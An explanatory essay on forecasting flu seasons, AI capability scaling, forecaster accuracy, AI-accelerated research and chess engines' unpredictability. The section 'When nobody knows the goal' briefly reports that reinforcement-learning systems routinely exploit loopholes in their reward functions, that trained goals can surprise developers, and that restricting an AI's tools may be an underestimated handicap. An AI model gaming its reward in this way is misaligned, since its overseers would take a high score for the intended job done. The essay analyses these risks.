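Recent evaluations show that ensembles still do well but don't always rank first. In the 2025–26 flu season, the official US ensemble ranked seventh of 39 models and was one of 12 that beat the baseline in every jurisdiction, according to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026). *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany* (Schienle, 2026) reports that in the 2024–25 season, the ensemble was among the best models but did not consistently beat the others. Results from 26 European countries over two winters were more like those for COVID-19 deaths in the US. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) found that the ensemble beat the individual models in most of these countries, though its forecast ranges were somewhat too narrow.

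Giving more weight to models with good recent results has not reliably improved combined forecasts. The conditions that suited a model may have passed by the time it is given a high weight. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, tested six weighting methods on three American flu seasons. At the national level, a weighted median based on the previous six weeks was more accurate than the unweighted median in the first two seasons but less accurate in the third, when hospital admissions rose and fell more abruptly. One weighted average had 3.6 times the unweighted median's error in the first season.

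Turning points remain difficult to predict. The CDC's ensemble missed both the rise in flu admissions in late December 2025 and the fall in mid-January. Many of the German models predicted that severe infections would start to decline in late January, but the decline began in mid-February. People probably change their behaviour much less for ordinary flu than they did for COVID-19, so their reactions are unlikely to explain all the missed turning points of the pandemic. In October 2026 the CDC announced a tool that can predict flu peaks up to three weeks early, according to WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026). The tool will be tested this winter on turning points, which earlier models predicted least well.

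AI systems can now write competitive forecasting models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) tested one such model on past data from the 2024–25 season. Its average score for COVID-19 admissions was 26, compared with 29 for the official ensemble (lower is better). *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) then tested AI-written models in real time during the 2025–26 season. An ensemble of these models matched or beat the CDC's ensembles. *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026) reports that a Google model also came first in the CDC's flu evaluation.

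## AI capabilities: scaling laws and forecasts of progress

Companies that train large language models need forecasts too, because a training run can last months and costs too much to repeat if the result disappoints. They can predict one number, the model's loss, very well. During training, the model processes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a 50 percent chance would have a loss of 0.69, compared with 2.30 at 10 percent.

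Loss falls as developers use more computing power for training, and it follows a formula called a scaling law:

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c.

Here C is the amount of computing. Developers find a, b and c by fitting the formula to models they have already trained. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much computing they used, because nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue, even after reading everything before it. The other term, aC^(−b), is the reducible loss.

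*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published scaling laws and gives b as about 0.154 for the reducible loss, if developers best balance model size against the amount of training text. Suppose C is 1 for a small training run, a is 1 and c is 1.7.

| Computing (C) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.40 |
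| 100 | 0.49 | 2.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 2.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 1.94 |

Each tenfold increase in computing removes 30 percent of the reducible loss. Halving it takes about 90 times as much computing.

A forecaster who left out c could still fit the first two rows perfectly, with b at about 0.05. The survey found that nearly all studies that leave out c report a value of b close to this. But for the largest run in the table, the forecaster's formula predicts a loss of 1.69, even though no amount of computing could bring the loss below 1.70.

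Loss is steady enough to forecast partly because it is an average over a huge number of words, so random variation from word to word cancels out, as the pushes of individual molecules do in a gas. Averaging does not explain why loss falls along this particular curve. Researchers found the curve by experiment, so they can't be certain it will hold for a model larger than any they have trained.

### Predicting GPT-4 before it existed

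OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successful forecast of this kind. Researchers trained smaller models by the same method, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and fitted the formula to these models' losses on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. They predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training began, without using any results from that run, and the prediction was very close. This would be like predicting the last row of the table above from runs no larger than the first.

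People who use a model care about what it can do rather than its loss. OpenAI therefore also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using models with at most a thousandth of its computing. The formula was

average of −ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k),

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and α and k are constants. Suppose a model solves each problem 1 percent of the time, so the left side is 4.6, and that every hundredfold increase in computing halves it. The next three values are 2.3, 1.15 and 0.58, which correspond to pass rates of 10, 32 and 56 percent. The formula is smooth, but someone who looked only at the pass rates would see them take off.

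The researchers recorded their predictions of GPT-4's performance before its training finished. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for one group and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

This method works only if the small models sometimes succeed. If they fail every attempt, their measured pass rate is zero and its logarithm is undefined, so there is no trend to extend. The researchers therefore used only problems that every model had solved at least once in many attempts. This restriction excludes abilities that no small model has shown, which are the ones people most want to know about before a larger model is released.

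Trends can also reverse. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must judge from the odds whether a bet was sensible, even though the outcome suggests the opposite. Larger models had been doing worse at this than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did better. OpenAI acknowledged that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

### The dispute over sudden jumps

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described many tasks on which small models scored close to chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. Models in the GPT-3 family, for example, abruptly became able to add and subtract numbers of a few digits at about 13 billion weights. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They traced the idea to Anderson's "More Is Different".

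Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, of Stanford University, replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has k independent steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and it gets credit only if every step is right. It then succeeds with probability p^k.

| Accuracy per step (p) | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
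|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 0.80 | 11% | practically 0 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

On the 100-step task, raising the accuracy per step from 50 to 90 percent leaves the success rate near zero, but raising it from 95 to 99 percent increases the success rate from less than 1 percent to more than a third.

Small tests exaggerate the jump in performance. A model that answers 0.1 percent of questions correctly has an 82 percent chance of getting none right on a 200-question test, in which case a graph would show its score as zero.

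Schaeffer and colleagues rescored models' arithmetic answers by how many digits were wrong, and the sudden jump in performance became a steady improvement. They also found that over 92 percent of the claimed jumps in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

The jumps still matter despite Schaeffer and colleagues' result. A program with one wrong line in a hundred may not run at all, so its user cares about p^k. The disagreement is mainly about whether anyone could have predicted the jumps. Their result offers some hope, because someone who measured p in small models and knew k could predict when a larger model would begin to succeed.

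Predicting a model's success on a long task from its accuracy on each step is difficult in practice, because errors are not independent and models can correct them. If errors were independent, a model that got each of 100 steps right 98 percent of the time would complete the whole task 13 percent of the time. If it also caught and fixed half of its mistakes, its success rate would rise to 37 percent. A forecaster who measured only the first attempt at each step would miss this improvement.

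Some jumps in performance may remain even when researchers use scores that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on some tasks stays at the level of guessing until a model's loss falls below a threshold, even with these scores. Once researchers know the threshold, they can use a scaling law to estimate how much computing power a model needs to cross it. But finding the threshold generally requires a model that has already crossed it.

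### From loss to tasks in 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of task performance are still much less reliable than forecasts of loss. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data on how task scores change as loss falls and found that a simple formula fitted well in only 39 percent of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

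Scaling laws for loss also describe only the first stage of making a modern AI system. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) lists three other sources of progress: rewarding models for solving problems (reinforcement learning), letting them compute for longer before answering, and giving them software that lets them act as agents. A model's loss after the first stage is weak evidence of how much the model will gain from these.

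The other sources of progress seem to have changed the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of ability and found strong evidence in three that progress since 2023 had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. Two lines fitted best, one for models trained to reason at length before answering and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several other curves also fitted each measure well, so Epoch AI could not tell exactly how fast progress was.

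A well-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of the software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, such as 50 or 80 percent, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR originally found that this horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a later analysis of its data, found a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models. In two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to 11 hours at the first rate and 116 hours at the second. According to the analysis, the faster rate may partly reflect METR's choice of tasks, which all involve coding, an area AI companies concentrate on.

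### Forecasters who expected too little

Human forecasters can consider more than a fitted curve, but most of them have underestimated recent progress in AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts predicted threats to humanity and some shorter-term events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI results that came about:

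| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, these give the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored better, at 0.25.

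The forecasters did not underestimate technological progress in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but did not beat an algorithm that simply extended the current trend.

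The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel on AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. A later survey, which opened on 20 April 2026, asked how long METR's 80 percent time horizon, then 1.5 hours, would be by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd dates that milestone to April, so the panel may have relied on outdated information about existing models as well as being too cautious about further progress.

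The biggest surprise came in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous problems carries a million-dollar prize. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 6 percent a year over the fifteen years. By Todd's account, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the problems in September 2026, about a year after the survey. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers had given a median date of about 2054 for a result of this kind.

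Superforecasters have not always been the slowest to expect progress. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the superforecasters surveyed expected AI to beat their own record on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting, by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. AI systems had probably matched that record by July 2026. Several of the superforecasters had warned that an early win would owe a lot to the test's design, partly because new systems entered every two weeks and one would eventually beat the record by chance.

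### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected in six months usually took between six and eighteen months.

Todd also checked his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that the best AI system would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most people's forecasts. The best score was 40 percent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, but the best system had scored 53 percent by the end of 2025.

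Revenue also grew faster than people expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, put the leading company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. In other respects, progress has been 70 to 90 percent as fast as in that scenario.

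Todd's conclusion does not extend to every effect of AI. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had a large effect on employment or economic output. He also chose which forecasts to score, and a period of fast progress makes anyone who always predicts fast progress look accurate. Company leaders have an interest in making bold predictions, so their record might look much worse after a slow year.

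One group forecast AI progress in 2025 quite well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through an AI newsletter and social media.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after OpenAI's o3 model) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
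| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Most of these people worked or studied in AI, and half of the group expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this later did about as well as the others, so a tendency to expect fast progress doesn't seem to be the only reason they did well. They were also forecasting only a year ahead and had recent scores to work from. They underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that even with the correct figure of $6.4 billion, an optimistic forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19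 billion.

### Mistakes the forecasters had in common

The main groups in the tournament and the panel mostly missed in the same direction on AI, so averaging their answers could not correct the errors. Todd describes one of his own mistakes that other people probably made too. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the new trend and the old one. This was a reasonable way to deal with uncertainty, but it would make forecasts for mathematics, programming and revenue all too low if the faster trend continued. Several misses in one year may therefore come from a single misjudgement about the pace of progress.

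The other mistake was to measure progress on a test in percentage points. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent may represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. A common way to allow for this is to convert scores into odds and assume that the odds grow by the same factor every year. On FrontierMath, the score rose from 2 percent at the end of 2024 to 40.7 percent a year later, so the odds grew about 34-fold, from 0.020 to 0.69. The same growth in odds over another year would bring the score to 96 percent, close to what happened.

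That success involves some hindsight, because the 24 percent that o3 scored when OpenAI announced it in December 2024 is an equally natural starting point. From there, the odds only doubled in 2025, and the same method predicts 60 percent for the end of 2026. Both forecasts beat Todd's 32 percent, but they differ so much that nobody could have used the method alone to predict how far ahead AI would be.

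A third shared problem was missing information. People outside AI companies usually see a model only when the company releases it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could have argued that progress had jumped once, with no change in its rate before or after. Results from unreleased models made that view untenable. Company leaders may have forecast better than outsiders partly because they had seen such results. To that extent, the forecasters' error came from a practical limit that more openness would reduce.

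### When AI speeds up AI research

Extending a trend works only while its causes stay the same. AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI systems, so advances in AI may change the rate of further progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) noted that in some economic models, automating this research produces many years of progress in months.

From August to October 2026, METR investigated how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR added that a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

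The main public evidence of acceleration is an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

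In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, though other factors probably contributed when it began in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence its staff had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

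If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If each used to contribute 0.5, and total progress doubles from 1 to 2 while computing still contributes 0.5, better methods must contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times the labour.

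New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve. The similarity is encouraging, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain.

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether research speeds up faster than the problems get harder. Suppose each step of progress doubles the speed of research, and each new step needs r times as much research as the one before. Each step then takes r/2 times as long as the last.

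| Extra difficulty per step (r) | Months for the first four steps | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | All later steps fit within 24 months |
| 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | All later steps fit within 48 months |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | The old trend continues |
| 3 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Progress slows down |

No real process could follow the first two rows forever, because chips, electricity or time for experiments would run short. But a forecaster who saw only the first step could not tell which row applied. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic had removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version.

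The acceleration came sooner than even specialists had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies this question closely, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

One possible bottleneck is judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a later METR study that included tasks whose answers could not be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check each answer, which is harder to arrange for tasks such as choosing what to research next.

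Suppose that such judgements take up 20 percent of researchers' time and that AI cannot help with them. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, work that used to take 100 days takes 28 (20 for the judgements and 8 for the rest), so research speeds up about 3.6 times. Until models learned to make those judgements too, research could go at most five times faster, even if the rest took no time.

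## Chess engines: predicting a stronger player

A forecast of how capable an AI system will be is not enough to predict what the system will do. Chess is a simple setting for studying predictions of behaviour, because chess programs have played better than any human since about 2005.

An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would do. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge met this problem when he tried to write about a person with artificially raised intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the website LessWrong, applies the idea to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have predicted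 all its moves, but they could predict that it would usually win. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed the argument in 2008, called this a "weird balance" between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes.

An imaginary player called RandomBlue makes the difference clearer. Before each turn, a person gives a probability for every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The person has the same expectations about either player's next move, but should expect very different results. Suppose the person always gives a total of 5 percent to moves that lose a piece for nothing. Deep Blue almost never makes such a move, but RandomBlue has a 13 percent chance of avoiding them for 40 moves (0.95⁴⁰). A move that looks bad probably is bad if RandomBlue made it, but if Deep Blue made it, the person has probably overlooked something.

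Forecasters can predict a win in this way only if they know the player's goal, the player is good at achieving it, and the setting allows that ability to affect the result. Greater skill gives no advantage in noughts and crosses, which adults already play perfectly. In chess, a player with only a king left cannot win, however good they are.

### The Elo formula

Chess players measure ability with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

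E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect 0.5. When D is 400, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or 0.909. When D is 800, E is 1/1.01, or 0.990. Over 100 games, the stronger player should score about 91 points in the first case and 99 in the second.

The result therefore gets easier to predict as the gap widens. If no games ended in draws, a forecaster using these probabilities would have an expected Brier score of 0.083 at 400 points and 0.010 at 800, compared with 0.25 for equal players. But the formula only summarises results from games where both sides start with the same pieces, so a rating gap is little help in predicting what would happen if one side started without a rook.

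### How often programs predict people's moves

Being stronger than someone is not enough to predict their moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, on games from the website Lichess. Stockfish chose the same move as the human player only 33 to 41 percent of the time. Limiting how far ahead it searched made it play worse, but not more like a weak human. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46 percent of moves.

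Researchers trained networks called Maia on human games, with a separate network for each skill level. Maia predicts the move a person would make rather than the best move, and it correctly predicted up to 52.9 percent of human moves. Letting it search ahead, which makes an engine stronger, lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compare later programs on a single set of 884,049 positions:

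| Program | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Original Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 (a general language model) | 53.7% |
| Allie | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Larger networks help less and less. The smallest Maia-3 network scored 55.4 percent, and one 16 times its size scored only 1.7 percentage points higher. Some of the remaining error probably arises because people with the same rating choose different moves in the same position.

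New information can reduce this error. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two nearly identical networks and gave only one of them the players' clock times. The clock raised accuracy from 55.5 to 56.2 percent overall, and from 56.6 to 59.1 percent when players had less than a twentieth of their starting time left. It helped more with matching the rate of serious mistakes. Players that short of time blundered on 11.6 percent of moves, compared with 11.4 percent for the network with the clock and 9.5 percent for the one without it. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the network with the clock a false time showing plenty left, its rate fell to 9.0 percent. A program can therefore closely match how often people blunder while still getting more than four moves in ten wrong.

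### Predicting the moves of a stronger player

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also measured how often different programs chose the same move, which allows a rough test of Vinge's argument. The table compares the Maia network trained on players rated around 1900 with Leela at four stages of its training. Leela's ratings are on its own scale, which differs from the human one.

| Leela's rating | Moves on which Maia agreed |
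|---|---|
| 1000 | 28% |
| 1600 | 36% |
| 2200 | 45% |
| 3200 | 63% |

Maia predicted the strongest version of Leela best. Early in training, Leela's moves were close to random and so hard to predict, whereas good players often find the same good move. Some of the agreement may also be because Maia's design came from Leela's. Stockfish, a far better player than Maia, matched the strongest Leela on only 47 percent of moves.

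The argument is about predicting every move, so this doesn't refute it. If each prediction had an independent 63 percent chance of being right, the chance of predicting 40 moves in a row would be about one in 100 million, and a single wrongly predicted move can decide a game.

Monroe and colleagues provide some evidence that predicting a strong player's moves and playing well are linked. They trained networks to predict the moves Leela chose after searching ahead, then had the networks play the move they gave the highest probability, without searching. The largest network reached a rating of about 2374 on a scale based on games between programs. Among small networks, a design change that made predictions 1.9 percentage points more accurate also added 83 rating points.

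Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* notes that the argument applies only to people without a machine's help. Someone with a copy of an engine can often find its next move by running the copy on the same position. As with Rule 30, this takes as much computation as the engine itself uses.

### Starting without a piece

Leela's developers have tested how much the setting matters by having it start games without some of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports a match in which a version trained for such games started without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. It won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. Each side had 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds per move.

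In November 2025, the chess engine Leela played 31 games without one of its rooks against 17 strong players in Jerusalem. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Chess players had long thought it obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any program in a slow game. These players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela took only seconds over most moves. Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71 percent, which corresponds to a lead of 155 points under the Elo formula. Its opponents' ratings averaged 2166, so Leela without a rook performed like a player rated 2321.

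Leela without a rook does far better when its opponents have less time to think. In blitz games against some of the world's top 50 players, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds per move, it scored 75 percent. Its opponents' ratings averaged 2714, so its performance rating was 2909. The extra thinking time in Jerusalem therefore helped the humans by roughly 600 rating points. Under the Elo formula, a player with a 600-point lead is expected to score 97 percent, compared with 50 percent for evenly matched players.

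Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a knight-odds match against a grandmaster called Liang. He lost six games and drew four at the same blitz speed. In the other four games, he won one and drew three.

Even with larger handicaps, engines can still beat strong players in fast games. In March 2026 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs these programs on his home computers, offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, met the challenge, winning by 20 points to 14.

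With a rook or queen missing, Leela would lose every game against perfect play. It wins because people make mistakes in complicated positions, so its results depend on how strong its opponents are and how long they have to think. The masters who thought an extra rook would be enough to beat it badly underestimated how much missing material greater skill can make up for.

### When nobody knows the goal

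Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program. The developers of a language model shape its behaviour by training it, and researchers have found that the resulting goals can surprise the developers. If a system's goal is unknown, the argument supports only the prediction that a very able system will probably achieve whatever it is aiming at.

Suppose two chess programs are equally strong, but one is built to win and the other to lose, and nobody knows which will play. The best forecast is a 50 percent chance that the program beats an ordinary player. Making both programs stronger would not improve this forecast, though it would make each program's result more extreme.

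*Vingean uncertainty* argues that some predictions are possible even then. If people found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could guess that it moved electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Many different goals require energy, so a capable system will probably acquire some. This is a pattern prediction in Hayek's sense. It may be enough to justify caution, but it doesn't specify how the system will use the energy.

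Even a goal that developers have written down can mislead them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that systems trained by reinforcement learning routinely find loopholes in their reward functions, the formulas that score their behaviour. In those cases, anyone who predicted a high score was right, but would have been wrong to assume that the score meant the system had done the intended job.

The third condition, room to act, is also harder to judge outside chess. Chaos leaves a pinball player little room to act, as AI Impacts argued, but nobody has a rating scale for persuading people or running a company. Restricting an AI system's tools or access to information is a handicap, and the masters in Jerusalem show how badly experts can misjudge whether a handicap is large enough.

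### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that people cannot predict "precisely and consistently" which actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

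The proof only rules out predicting every decision a smarter agent makes. A superintelligence would play noughts and crosses the way a careful child does, and people could predict its answer to 2 + 2. Some of its decisions must differ from people's, but the proof doesn't establish how many. Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. Maia's record with Leela shows the opposite pattern, at least in positions from human games.

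Yampolskiy concedes that people can do better than chance at predicting such a system's actions. He also accepts that they can often predict its overall behaviour, as they can with a gas, and cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's work on automata on this point. He quotes two people who think more is possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that the values of whoever builds a superintelligence would indicate which futures are likely, and the physicist Michael Nielsen would use the laws of physics to rule out some futures.

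Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI an impossibility". That does not follow from the proof. A chess program that checks every move against the rules before making it will never make an illegal move, although nobody can say which legal move it will choose. Yampolskiy also relies on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result about whether programs stop to other kinds of behaviour. Like the undecidability of Rule 110, the theorem rules out a method that works for every case. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially if they design it with the proof in mind. The real obstacle is that nobody has a complete list of harmful actions, as chess has for illegal moves.

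### What nobody can list beforehand

In a July 2026 paper in *Artificial intelligence*, Roli, Succi and Kauffman distinguish unpredictable outcomes from "unprestatable" ones. An outcome is unpredictable if nobody can say which possibility will occur, and unprestatable if nobody can even list the possibilities beforehand. They give the evolution of life and some human art as examples of the unprestatable. They argue that today's AI systems are to some extent unpredictable but not unprestatable, and that this limits what such systems can create.

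Forecasters benefit from having a list of the possible outcomes. If a chess position has 20 legal moves, someone who knows nothing about chess can give each a probability of 5 percent and be well calibrated. Without a list, a forecaster has to set aside some probability for "something else" and has little basis for deciding how much.

Chess fits their description of AI, since the rules fix every possible game in advance. A language model seems to fit too. A model that chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, and anyone could define the full list today. Every possible novel could be listed in the same way, because novelists choose from a fixed set of letters. If human writing is unprestatable, the reason must be what the words mean or what people do with them, and an AI system's words can also acquire new meanings and uses.

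Kauffman and Roli's earlier work does concern uses. *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021) argues that set theory cannot capture the opportunities objects offer to living things, so no theory based on it could deduce how life will evolve. *Emergence of Organisms* gives the example of a floor-sweeping robot that hits an obstacle and gets a dent, which happens to fit the bumps on the floor near its charging sockets. The robot can now reach the sockets faster, an advantage its designers never listed.

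This example counts against a sharp line between AI and life. A program that only produces text may have a fixed set of outputs, but one that controls a robot or runs experiments can meet opportunities nobody listed. *AI Finds A Way* mentions programs that proposed scientific experiments which researchers first dismissed as impossible and later found to work. These experiments may all have been combinations of parts the programmers had specified, so they don't settle the matter. It is hard to think of a result that would, since after any surprise someone can describe a larger set of possibilities that included it.

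A complete list of possibilities may not help much in practice. Every game Leela won in Jerusalem was on the list of possible chess games, but that did not help the people who lost to it.

### Predicting success instead of actions

Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, respond to such worries by changing what people try to predict. Passengers in a self-driving car need to know whether they will arrive safely, not every turn the car will make. Zhou and colleagues propose training a second model, called an assessor, on records of which tasks a system has done well or badly. Before each new task, the assessor estimates the system's chance of success, and people can refuse the task if the estimate is too low.

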